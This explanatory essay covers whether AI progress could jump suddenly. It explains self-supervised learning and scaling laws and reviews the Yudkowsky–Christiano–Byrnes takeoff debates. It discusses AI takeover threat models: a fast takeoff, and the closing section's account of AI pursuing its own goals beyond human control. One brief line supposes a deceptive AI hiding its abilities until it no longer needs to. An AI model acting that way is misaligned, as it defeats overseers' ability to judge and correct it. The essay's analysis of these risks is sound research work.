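# Sudden jumps in deep learning progress, and whether self-supervised learning could cause a steep takeoff

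## The claim and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains neural networks, which are made of many simple, connected numerical units, on data. It is used in chatbots, speech recognition and image recognition. Its progress since about 2010 has come from new methods, faster hardware and larger datasets. Forecasters disagree about how much each contributed, and about whether progress has been fairly steady or has come in a few leaps with long periods of little change between them. The second question matters for planning because a leap to human-level AI would leave little time to prepare.

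According to one view, AI ability stays flat for years because researchers lack the right architecture (the layout of a network's computation), then rises abruptly when someone finds it. The usual candidates for past jumps are AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the transformer, the 2017 architecture used in current language models. Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, needs no labels from people, so it can use very large amounts of data and compute (the arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model). On this view, enough of both could turn the next rise into a takeoff, a period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

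Parts of this claim appear in several places. The "one algorithm" argument is close to the first half of it. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, sets out this argument in order to assess it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of a person's mental work. The argument is that if a technology is simple, inventors may find it in one or a few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step will bring a great deal of progress at once. Intelligence might be such a technology, partly because evolution produced it fairly quickly and because the mental moves needed for the board game Go might be most of what other thinking needs.

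AI Impacts finds the argument weak, but distinguishes two cases. If nobody has the algorithm yet, ability might jump when someone finds it. If researchers already have it, they are only waiting for enough hardware, which normally accumulates gradually. So the claim depends on something important still being undiscovered.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, with the human brain as proof that it can exist. In the earlier *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), Byrnes guessed that researchers would find architectures able to do what the brain's learning processes do, and that AGI would follow shortly afterwards. Byrnes thought it possible but somewhat less likely that an enormous transformer would be enough, and declined to guess at dates.

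*Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff*, a short blog post, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on one architecture. Its first premise is that the ability to generalize is "lumpy", meaning that a lot of input sometimes yields little and a little input sometimes yields a lot. If takeoff begins at some threshold of generalization, a small amount of extra input might carry machines over it.

### How a neural network learns

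*Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes neural networks as many simple units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function replaces any negative sum with zero. For example, with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1, the unit outputs 4. If the second weight is −1 instead, the sum is −2 and the unit outputs 0. Large networks stack such units in layers and have billions of weights.

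The architecture determines which units feed into which, and how. An LSTM, an older design for text, reads one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. A transformer uses a method called attention, which lets each position in a text draw directly on other positions. Attention scores how relevant each of them is to the current position, converts the scores into shares that sum to 1, and blends the information in those proportions. People choose the architecture before training starts, and training then sets the weights, so an ordinary training run, however long, will not turn an LSTM into a transformer.

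To train a network one needs a measure of how wrong it is, and that measure is the loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss by small steps. For each weight *w*, it works out how the loss *L* would change if the weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the learning rate η scales the step. If the slope is 2 and η is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02.

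### Self-supervised learning, step by step

Byrnes describes self-supervised learning as hiding part of the data and training a system to predict it from the rest. One of his examples is a film of a falling rock. To predict the frame a few seconds ahead, a model has to account for the rock stopping when it reaches the ground, so predicting better requires learning something about how rocks behave.

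With text, the usual version of self-supervised learning hides the next word and trains the model to predict it. In the sentence "The rock fell to the ground," the model sees "The" and gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training then compares those probabilities with the actual next word, "rock". The loss for that word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero when *p* is close to 1, and large when *p* is close to 0. The probabilities in this table are invented, but language models are trained with the same arithmetic.

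| What the model sees | Hidden word | Probability given to it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | rock | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The rock | fell | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The rock fell | to | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| The rock fell to | the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| The rock fell to the | ground | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to 9.21, or 1.84 per word. A model would have the same average loss if it always narrowed the next word to about six equally likely options (e to the power 1.84 is roughly 6.3). If it instead gave equal probability to every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary, its loss would be 10.8 per word.

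Training then adjusts the model's weights. The model gives each candidate word a score and calculates the probabilities from these scores. Gradient descent raises the score of the right word in proportion to the probability it lacked, here 0.5 for "ground", and lowers the score of each wrong word in proportion to the probability it received, which might be 0.2 for "floor". An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed, so that all of them can be adjusted accordingly. If the model now gives "ground" a probability of 0.60, the loss on that word drops from 0.69 to 0.51, and the average for the sentence drops from 1.84 to 1.81. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

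Next-word prediction needs no human labels, because the correct answer is the next word in the text. The idea is also old. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* recounts that in a 1948 paper, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used statistics to predict English text and introduced entropy, the basis of the loss above. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, the ancestor of the units in today's networks, followed in 1957. Language models stayed weak for the next half century even though the task was already known.

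In the masked variant, which the 2018 language model BERT made well known, the hidden words can be anywhere in the passage, and the model can use the words on both sides. The loss works the same way. Images and video are harder because there are far too many possible next frames to give each one a probability. Contrastive learning is one way around this. The model scores each pair, such as a video and a proposed continuation, by how badly the two fit. Training lowers the score for real pairs and raises it for mismatched ones. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton explain that the difficulty is finding useful mismatches, which are the ones the model still wrongly gives low scores.

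Developers pretrain language models with self-supervised learning. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers then tune the model for use, partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outcomes such as a correct answer.

### The scaling law

When researchers train similar models with different amounts of compute, the final losses tend to fall close to a smooth curve. A common formula for it, called a scaling law, is

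L = E + A · C^(−α)

Here *L* is the loss at the end of training and *C* is the compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several sensible words a writer will pick. *A* sets the size of the removable part of the loss, and the exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.

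Suppose α is 0.15, *E* is 1.70 and a model has a loss of 2.00, so 0.30 of its loss is removable. Ten times the compute cuts the removable part by 29 percent and brings the loss to about 1.91. A hundred times the compute brings it to 1.85. Each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, and the formula contains no jumps.

A better architecture can change the formula's constants. Lowering *A* by 29 percent has the same effect as using ten times the compute, whatever the size of the model. Researchers call that factor of ten a compute-equivalent gain. Raising α instead gives an advantage that grows with compute, which would fit a steep leap much better. However, the formula covers only loss. In principle, a small fall in loss could come with a large gain on a particular task, and a large fall could come with almost no gain.

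### Three curves that are easy to confuse

"Sudden progress" in AI can mean a jump on any of three graphs. The first plots one model's ability over the course of a training run. The second plots the ability of finished models against their scale, meaning their size or the compute used to train them. The third plots the ability of the best model available at each date.

A made-up case shows how much these can differ. Suppose every model scores about 5 percent on some test for most of its training run, then jumps to its final score within an hour. Suppose also that finished models score 60 percent with one unit of compute and gain ten points with each tenfold increase. Two laboratories train such models for four years. One multiplies its compute by ten every year. The other keeps its compute constant until the last year, then multiplies it by a thousand.

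| Year | Compute, steady laboratory | Score | Compute, late laboratory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 10 | 70% | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 100 | 80% | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 90% |

The score jumps sharply during every training run. It shows no jump when plotted against compute, because it rises by ten points for each tenfold increase. Over calendar time, the scores of the laboratory that scales up steadily rise in a straight line. The scores of the laboratory that scales up late stay flat and then jump by thirty points, even though it has no new idea.

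The claim is mainly about progress over calendar time. A network that suddenly learns a skill halfway through training is weak evidence for it, because finished models may still improve smoothly from year to year. A plateau across successive finished models followed by a jump is better evidence, but only after someone has checked that the jump did not come from a bigger training budget.

### Measuring a jump

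AI Impacts uses "technological discontinuity" to mean an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. If chess programs gain 40 rating points a year and a new one is 200 points above the trend, the discontinuity is five years.

AI Impacts itself uses chess as an illustration. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and its records show a jump in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates what appears to be the same jump to 2008 and estimates it at four years of progress, less than the ten years the group looks for in its historical studies.

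Part of that jump came from faster computers. The association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz machine to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook its predecessor, so the two changes appear as a single jump. Other rating lists also showed large jumps without changing hardware, so the new software accounted for much of the increase. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at that time. Katja Grace, whose 2013 report AI Impacts quotes, found that this was roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the jumps elsewhere.

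The measure can't size the leap if ability really was flat beforehand. Past progress per year would then be zero, so any later gain, however small, would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts concedes that its measure is no help in such cases. Sizing a leap after a plateau requires a longer stretch of history, or a broader measure that was still rising, and the answer will depend on that choice.

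### Sudden arrival, fast growth and takeoff

People have used the phrase "hard takeoff" for two different events. One is "sudden emergence", which an entry of that name on Issa Rice's wiki describes as a scenario in which AI systems mostly matter little until one jump produces extremely capable ones. The other is "explosive aftermath", which is very fast growth after AGI exists. The entry credits the term "sudden emergence" to Ben Garfinkel, whose *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) treats the two as separate hypotheses. Either could happen without the other. AGI might arrive after decades of small steps and then improve explosively, or it might arrive overnight and stay near human level for years because running it takes all the available hardware.

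The claim is that a new architecture brings the sudden arrival, and self-supervised learning on plentiful compute brings the growth afterwards. This depends largely on a hardware overhang, which is compute that already exists and that a new method could use at once. AI Impacts makes a related point about brain size. If more hardware had always brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. Extra hardware could therefore cause a leap only if the chance to profit from it opened suddenly, and the only cause AI Impacts suggests for this is a newly found algorithm.

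Continuous progress can also be fast. A quantity that grows as 1/(10 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years, takes five years to double, then two and a half years to double again, then a year and a quarter. By the middle of the tenth year it doubles within three months, and the curve has no break before then. AI that helps to build better AI could produce growth of this kind. AI Impacts would not strictly count that as a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though people living through it might hardly notice the difference. A takeoff is steep if it lasts months rather than decades, whether or not a jump sets it off. A jump can also happen without a takeoff, as in 2008, when chess programs advanced by several years' worth of progress at once.

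## The view that progress waits for the right idea

The dispute over sudden leaps is older than the transformer. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to 2008, when thousands of blog readers followed a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which each invention makes later ones possible, while Yudkowsky expected a far more abrupt one. In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the question again with Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback.

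### Thresholds and the chimpanzee

Yudkowsky accepts that the inputs to AI may grow smoothly, but holds that smooth inputs can have sudden effects. The standard example is a nuclear pile. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of these that go on to split another atom. If a pile starts with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 rounds it has about 45 at a factor of 0.999 and about 22 billion at a factor of 1.001. The physics is the same in both cases, and the amount of uranium differs only slightly.

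*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument. It grants that some measures of AI progress look steady, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It then points out that a human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's, with no extra module for engineering, though it is three or four times larger and wired somewhat differently. The brains of human ancestors grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon.

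Natural selection favoured ancestors who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, but the resulting brain could also design nuclear power plants, which no ancestor had needed to do. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small set of genetic changes must have brought many abilities at once. If such changes exist for brains, similar ones may exist for AI, and developers could come across them without knowing beforehand that they were close.

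The website suggests, without claiming to know, that the change was language, abstract concepts that made language worth having, or a mixture of factors that all had to be good enough together. For AI, the missing piece might be long-term memory, the ability to keep learning after training, or the ability to build better AI. Making the next model three or four times larger might be enough, or the field might need a new architecture and another decade of research.

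The comparison of sizes is loose. The same page notes that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and that an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, four years later, about 1.8 trillion. That is a factor of 1,200, equivalent to repeating the increase from chimpanzee to human brain size more than five times. Language models became much more useful over those years, but they did not surpass people the way people surpassed chimpanzees. Either the threshold lies at a still larger size, or size was not what mattered. The book predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks people in essentially every field, will be fatal whether it arrives quickly or slowly, so its main conclusion doesn't depend on the answer.

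### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies that evolution selected for surviving offspring, not for technology, and being slightly better at teaching or abstract thought may have helped an ape very little. Technological ability was a by-product, and a by-product can improve suddenly. Someone who has studied the violin for ten years and then picks up a viola will show a leap on a graph of viola playing, although their musicianship grew steadily. AI developers, however, select for usefulness at every step. If general intelligence is useful even in a weak form, they should find the weak form first and sell it.

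*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a similar reply to a related version of the argument, which holds that evolution, a slow process, produced a much faster one in human learning and culture, and that AI training will do the same. The essay answers that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. The book's website concedes one important difference, which is that early humans had to invent language and science, whereas AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start.

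Yudkowsky does not think this removes the evidence. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small change with very wide effects, so such a change was possible. The way culture is passed on may explain how a small change could have such effects. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts for 1/(1 − *p*) generations on average. That is 10 generations at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Steady gains in copying accuracy therefore produce faster and faster gains in how much a group can accumulate, even if someone were selecting for culture on purpose.

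Developers can also overlook good ideas. Much of the field turned away from neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the networks' limits. Hardware keeps getting cheaper while an idea is overlooked, so one that would have brought a modest gain when it first became possible may bring a large one later. The human case shows that a jump in general ability is possible, but as a single case it gives little idea of how likely a jump is when thousands of people are looking for one.

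### Why a valuable idea can stay unfound

One objection to this view is that if a simple change were worth trillions of dollars, one might expect somebody to have made it already. Yudkowsky answers with an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who argues that the world still holds "secrets", truths that people could discover but mostly haven't. Investors and talented people go where the profits are already visible, and they may miss an important approach close by. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with what the world spent on travelling machines. When a team of about 15 people at DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, many firms were investing heavily in better software, but no team of similar size and backing was attempting the same thing. Yudkowsky adds that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and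 a tenth of its transactions.

These examples depend on how broadly one defines a field. Few people were working on powered aeroplanes in 1903, but flight as a whole was fairly busy because many people were working on balloons and airships. After any surprise, one can define the field narrowly enough to make it look neglected. A useful test would be to predict which areas of AI research have too few people for steady progress, but Yudkowsky and Christiano could not agree on bets that would settle the question.

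### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, argues that the missing idea is the learning algorithm of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it runs more or less one uniform algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns everything from vision to physics with the help of a few neighbouring structures.

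Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the six layers of the cortex do. Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that does what the cortex does, including founding companies and inventing new sciences. Existing simulations are only toy models, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered, although people have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for it.

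Byrnes also expects the algorithm to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes, which limits the algorithm's complexity only loosely. A commenter on the post pointed out that it leaves plenty of room for 20 separate innovations, each hard to find.

The algorithm's main attraction is that one design works for everything. Byrnes thinks no research will be needed to adapt it to each new job, just as a person practising with an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours. People who expect language models to become AGI tend to imagine AI doing that research.

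Others doubt that the cortex works so differently from today's networks. One commenter quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter also noted that several rival architectures now match the transformer without clearly beating it, which would make sense if scale mattered more than design. Another replied that these architectures might all share the same flaw. A third commenter, who had modelled deeper parts of the brain, thought that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same kind of thing and that AGI will be a language model with some extra parts attached. The brain proves that a machine can learn as people do, but it doesn't settle whether today's networks already have most of what that requires. On that question, Byrnes mainly states a belief that language models will never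 reach that point, however much developers add to them.

### Why the new method would look irrelevant until late

A language model starts by imitating human text, which already contains much of what people know. This gives it useful abilities early but, in Byrnes's view, limits how capable it can eventually become. A brain-like system would not get this head start. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself. Such a system has to work up to the level of a skilled person, but once it gets there, Byrnes argues, it can pass the best people with more training and very little new research.

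A new method will also attract little money or attention until it can do something that language models can't, and by then it must be using language and doing real intellectual work. Byrnes cannot think of an obstacle that would stop such a system from becoming superintelligent but wouldn't have stopped it earlier. Until shortly before superintelligence, the method might look like probabilistic programming does today, a niche that has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but is ignored by most of the field.

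Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the longest reply in the comments and quantified the AlphaZero comparison. Between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, an earlier version of the program, AlphaGo Zero, went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt warned that curves over training time can make progress look too fast. Allowing for this, Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gap of 5.5 standard deviations, would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects each tenfold increase in compute to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability near the top of the human range. At that rate, the same gap would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

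The comparison is even weaker in calendar time, since chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes replied that the older Go programs correspond to language models, and AlphaGo and its successors to the new method. Greenblatt accepted the match but argued that, on that pattern, language models would first automate a good deal of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using an enormous amount of compute. That would be a fast change, but not one that a small group could bring about with a few chips.

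### A steep takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps in the same week. Even training from scratch would need something like one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics chip). In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips, which is still cheap.

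Many accounts of a steep takeoff rely on AI that improves itself, and this one does not. Byrnes explains the difference with a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the automation of AI research, also describes a fast takeoff, but by Byrnes's account it needs millions of person-years of research to make the same progress. A thousand people would take a thousand years to do one million person-years of work, so AI has to do most of it. Fifteen people could do thirty person-years of work in two years without AI's help. AI that is good at AI research might speed up the final part of the work, but Byrnes thinks that any system able to do that would already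 be good at everything else, so the critical part would be over.

Byrnes presents these figures as guesses. The compute figure comes from opinions about what the brain calculates, and the post does not defend it. It is a thousandth of what language models used in 2022, or about 2 × 10^22 operations, given that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. A commenter estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, which is 15 times more, and that this much training would cost about $200,000 in 2025. A small company could pay for either. The time estimate depends more on its assumption. Byrnes expects training from random settings to adult ability to take a couple of weeks, assuming that AI would learn at least 100 times faster than a person. At exactly 100 times, 20 years of growing up would take ten weeks, and two weeks would require a factor of about 500.

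If the estimates are roughly right, the new kind of AI will become superintelligent while its developers are still testing it, before anyone has put it to work. Byrnes thinks a group with a large lead and good secrecy could slow things down by months at best. He suggests, with little confidence, that all this might begin in 5 to 25 years.

### Would someone have found it already?

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly and many years later than they could have, but lists some exceptions: wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Byrnes also gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which nobody has solved despite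 the promise of a million dollars and lasting fame. Byrnes adds that billions of dollars might not have been enough either, and that a proof could be hard to find without being complicated.

The hypothesis is no longer open. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's language model, Claude. Understanding AI reported this that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

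Byrnes's narrow point still holds, because the prize had been offered for years without leading to a proof, even though one was possible all along. The remark about money remains unsettled, because AI companies spent their billions on general tools, not number theory.

The proof is stronger evidence against another prediction in the same post. Byrnes expected language models to help research as search engines and code libraries do, not to work as independent researchers. Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude contributed far more to the proof than a search engine could have. A language model might therefore help find a missing learning algorithm too. Byrnes had considered this possibility but thought it made little difference, because the danger begins once the algorithm exists, whoever finds it.

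None of this is evidence about whether a missing algorithm exists. A mathematician can state exactly what a proof must establish and have a computer check the result, but nobody can specify "the algorithm of the cortex" that precisely, and testing a candidate takes experiments.

### Early versions, imitation and the missing bottleneck

Greenblatt's main objection is that a clumsy version of the new method will come before the efficient one. Developers will probably run this version first on a huge cluster and combine it with language models. Greenblatt expects someone to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using far more hardware, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. This could happen even if the new method has a simple core. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but they still took many years of work.

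Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that are useful on their own, because natural selection proceeds by small changes that each have to be useful. Someone who had found only a few of these parts might have an AGI that was very expensive, or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker. Byrnes answered that weaker versions will certainly exist but will not impress anybody, because a system without the essential parts will do nothing that language models can't. A further comment supported him with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines that worked, but a person copying a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This comparison supports Byrnes's argument more if researchers copy the brain than if they find the algorithm through their own experiments.

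Greenblatt next suggested mixing imitation into the new method. People learn partly from what others do, and a brain-like system might do even better with a vast amount of human text to imitate. It would then become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and the rise would be smoother. Byrnes replied with an imaginary student, Alice, who hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means. If a device in her head made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up, she would understand less. Alice benefits from predicting what Bob would say, but not from being compelled to say it. Greenblatt thought the distinction mattered little as long as developers can find some way to get value from human data.

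Byrnes had a second defence. His claim covers only the distance from "doing things that language models can't" to superintelligence, so the mixture falls outside it if it is no better than a language model. This defence also narrows the claim, because the starting point rises as language models improve. A short final advance from a very high starting point would be less dramatic than the event in the post's title, "Brain in a box in a basement".

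The last exchange is about what would hold progress back. Christiano's view of takeoff suggests that machine advantages such as speed and easy copying would arrive before human-level reasoning and make up for its absence. Byrnes replies that the ingredients can't all arrive early in this way. A smooth rise requires some shortcoming that is slow to fix, one that lets the system do impressive work but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of anything that fits, and adds that once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them with the details.

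Greenblatt offered efficiency as a candidate. The first version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. Until then, progress would depend on how fast developers could enlarge their clusters or chipmakers could produce more chips. Efficiency gains in language models have come over years, but in a July 2026 addition to the post, Byrnes argues that those gains arose from features a brain-like system would lack, mainly a heavy reliance on data and compute. His reply therefore depends again on the disputed claim that the new algorithm would be simple and need little compute.

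Greenblatt put the chance of the extreme version at about 3 percent. In that version, a small team with computing power equivalent to fewer than 32 H100s (a data-centre chip) goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. This is much narrower than Byrnes's forecast, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt thought a sudden gain worth at least two years of overall AI progress was more likely, putting the chance at about 10 percent before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20 percent before AI becomes vastly superhuman.

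## The view that progress is gradual and follows compute

Greenblatt objected to Byrnes that a clumsy version of a method will come before an efficient one. Paul Christiano had already built a general case on this idea in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which took Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. Christiano argued that if engineers can build something very valuable this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, and that version would also have been very valuable. He therefore expects weaker AI to have changed the world a great deal before anyone builds AI that could change it overnight.

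### Why investment comes before the crossover

This argument allows for new ideas. Christiano thinks most new technologies start out worse than what they replace and need years of work to catch up, as digital computers and early cars did. In a small field, nobody may pay attention to a new technology until it is ahead, but in a big field people usually notice sooner and invest heavily while it is still behind.

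Suppose an old method scores 100 and improves by 10 percent a year, while a new one scores 20 and improves by 50 percent a year. The new method overtakes the old one after a little over five years. The growth rate of the best available score then rises from 10 to 50 percent a year, but the score itself never jumps, and anyone who had plotted both curves could have predicted the change.

Christiano relies on two generalisations: giant jumps are rare where many people are already making steady progress, and many people will be working wherever a lot of money is at stake. In 2021 Yudkowsky offered a possible counterexample, EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. The writer Gwern estimated that the best version of its predecessor, DeepMind's MuZero, would have needed about four times as many. Christiano replied that another fourfold gain was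 not shocking, because he guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, and because nobody seemed to have tuned MuZero to learn from so little play. Yudkowsky answered that if two years of neglect can explain away a jump, the work that leads to AGI might be just as neglected.

Christiano has also argued from revenue, at a time when he expected general-purpose AI to earn about $1 billion in 2023. On the gradual view, revenue should climb into the tens of trillions of dollars before growth becomes explosive. On the sudden view, the climb could stop almost anywhere, so Christiano treated each of the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion as equally likely to contain the stopping point. Reaching $1 billion rules out a third of that range and shifts the odds towards the gradual view by 3 to 2. Reaching $100 billion would shift them by 3 to 1 in total.

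Byrnes objected that believing in a sudden takeoff doesn't imply any forecast of language-model revenue, just as conservation of energy doesn't imply a particular half-life for tritium. Christiano replied that the belief does rule out ordinary AI transforming the world first, because the takeoff would then have been gradual whatever came later. High revenue is therefore evidence only against people who expected ordinary AI to stall early, and Byrnes can accept that ordinary AI might become as important as the internet.

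### The four-year test

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a test that Christiano proposed to make the disagreement checkable. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year.

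*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a short post on the test, treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table uses that model with human output fixed at 100. Year 0 is the start of the first one-year doubling.

| Year | Total if AI output triples yearly | Total if AI output grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 101 | 100 |
| −3 | 104 | 100 |
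| −2 | 111 | 101 |
| −1 | 133 | 107 |
| 0 | 200 | 133 |
| 1 | 400 | 267 |

In the tripling case, output almost doubles in the four years before year 0, and ordinary human-driven growth would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though annual growth rises from 7 percent to 100 percent in three years. In the fivefold case, output grows by only a third in the four years before the explosion, so the takeoff counts as fast. Neither column contains a jump. The test measures how much warning economic growth provides, not whether the underlying curve is smooth.

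AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the test's four-to-one ratio to estimates of world output going back to prehistory, and found that output had failed the test at least once. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC without having doubled within any earlier 4,000-year period. It probably also failed between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, though records from that period are sparse. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

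Yudkowsky thinks world output is the wrong thing to watch, because regulators may keep useful AI out of the economy for years and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it no longer needs to. A price index also barely reflects the difference between a large price drop and a far larger one if the other prices in it stay the same. If AI makes half of a basket of goods ten times cheaper and doesn't affect the other half, the basket costs 55 percent of what it did. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about 50 percent of what it did.

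World output would show only very late who was right, so Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that could be settled sooner. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the one they found. Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. AI systems reached gold in 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result. He had said beforehand that this might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, since it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than gradual scaling. He had also warned that it would be only weak evidence about crowded fields, because few people had been investing in automated proof.

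### Gradual progress can be fast

*Davidson on takeoff speeds* introduces a model from Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report is the fullest version of the idea that progress follows compute. Davidson defines "effective compute" as physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from better software. Takeoff time is roughly the remaining distance in effective compute divided by the speed at which spending, chips and software are adding to effective compute.

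Davidson measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point where it could do all of them. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives a 50 percent chance that this takes less than three years, 25 percent that it takes less than one, and about 10 percent that it takes less than three months. His model assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling current methods. It therefore shows that a short takeoff doesn't require a new architecture, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a new architecture is.

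Christiano has recently made the same point more forcefully. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) calls him a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. In November 2026, in the first of three public lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), define a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people no more able to stop them than one person could stop the US military.

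Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to go more slowly but still considers the risk exceptionally high. He stresses that any estimate is subjective, because there is no set of comparable past events to count. His views have also changed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. Over two months, his probability that AI progress would keep accelerating rose from a half to about two-thirds.

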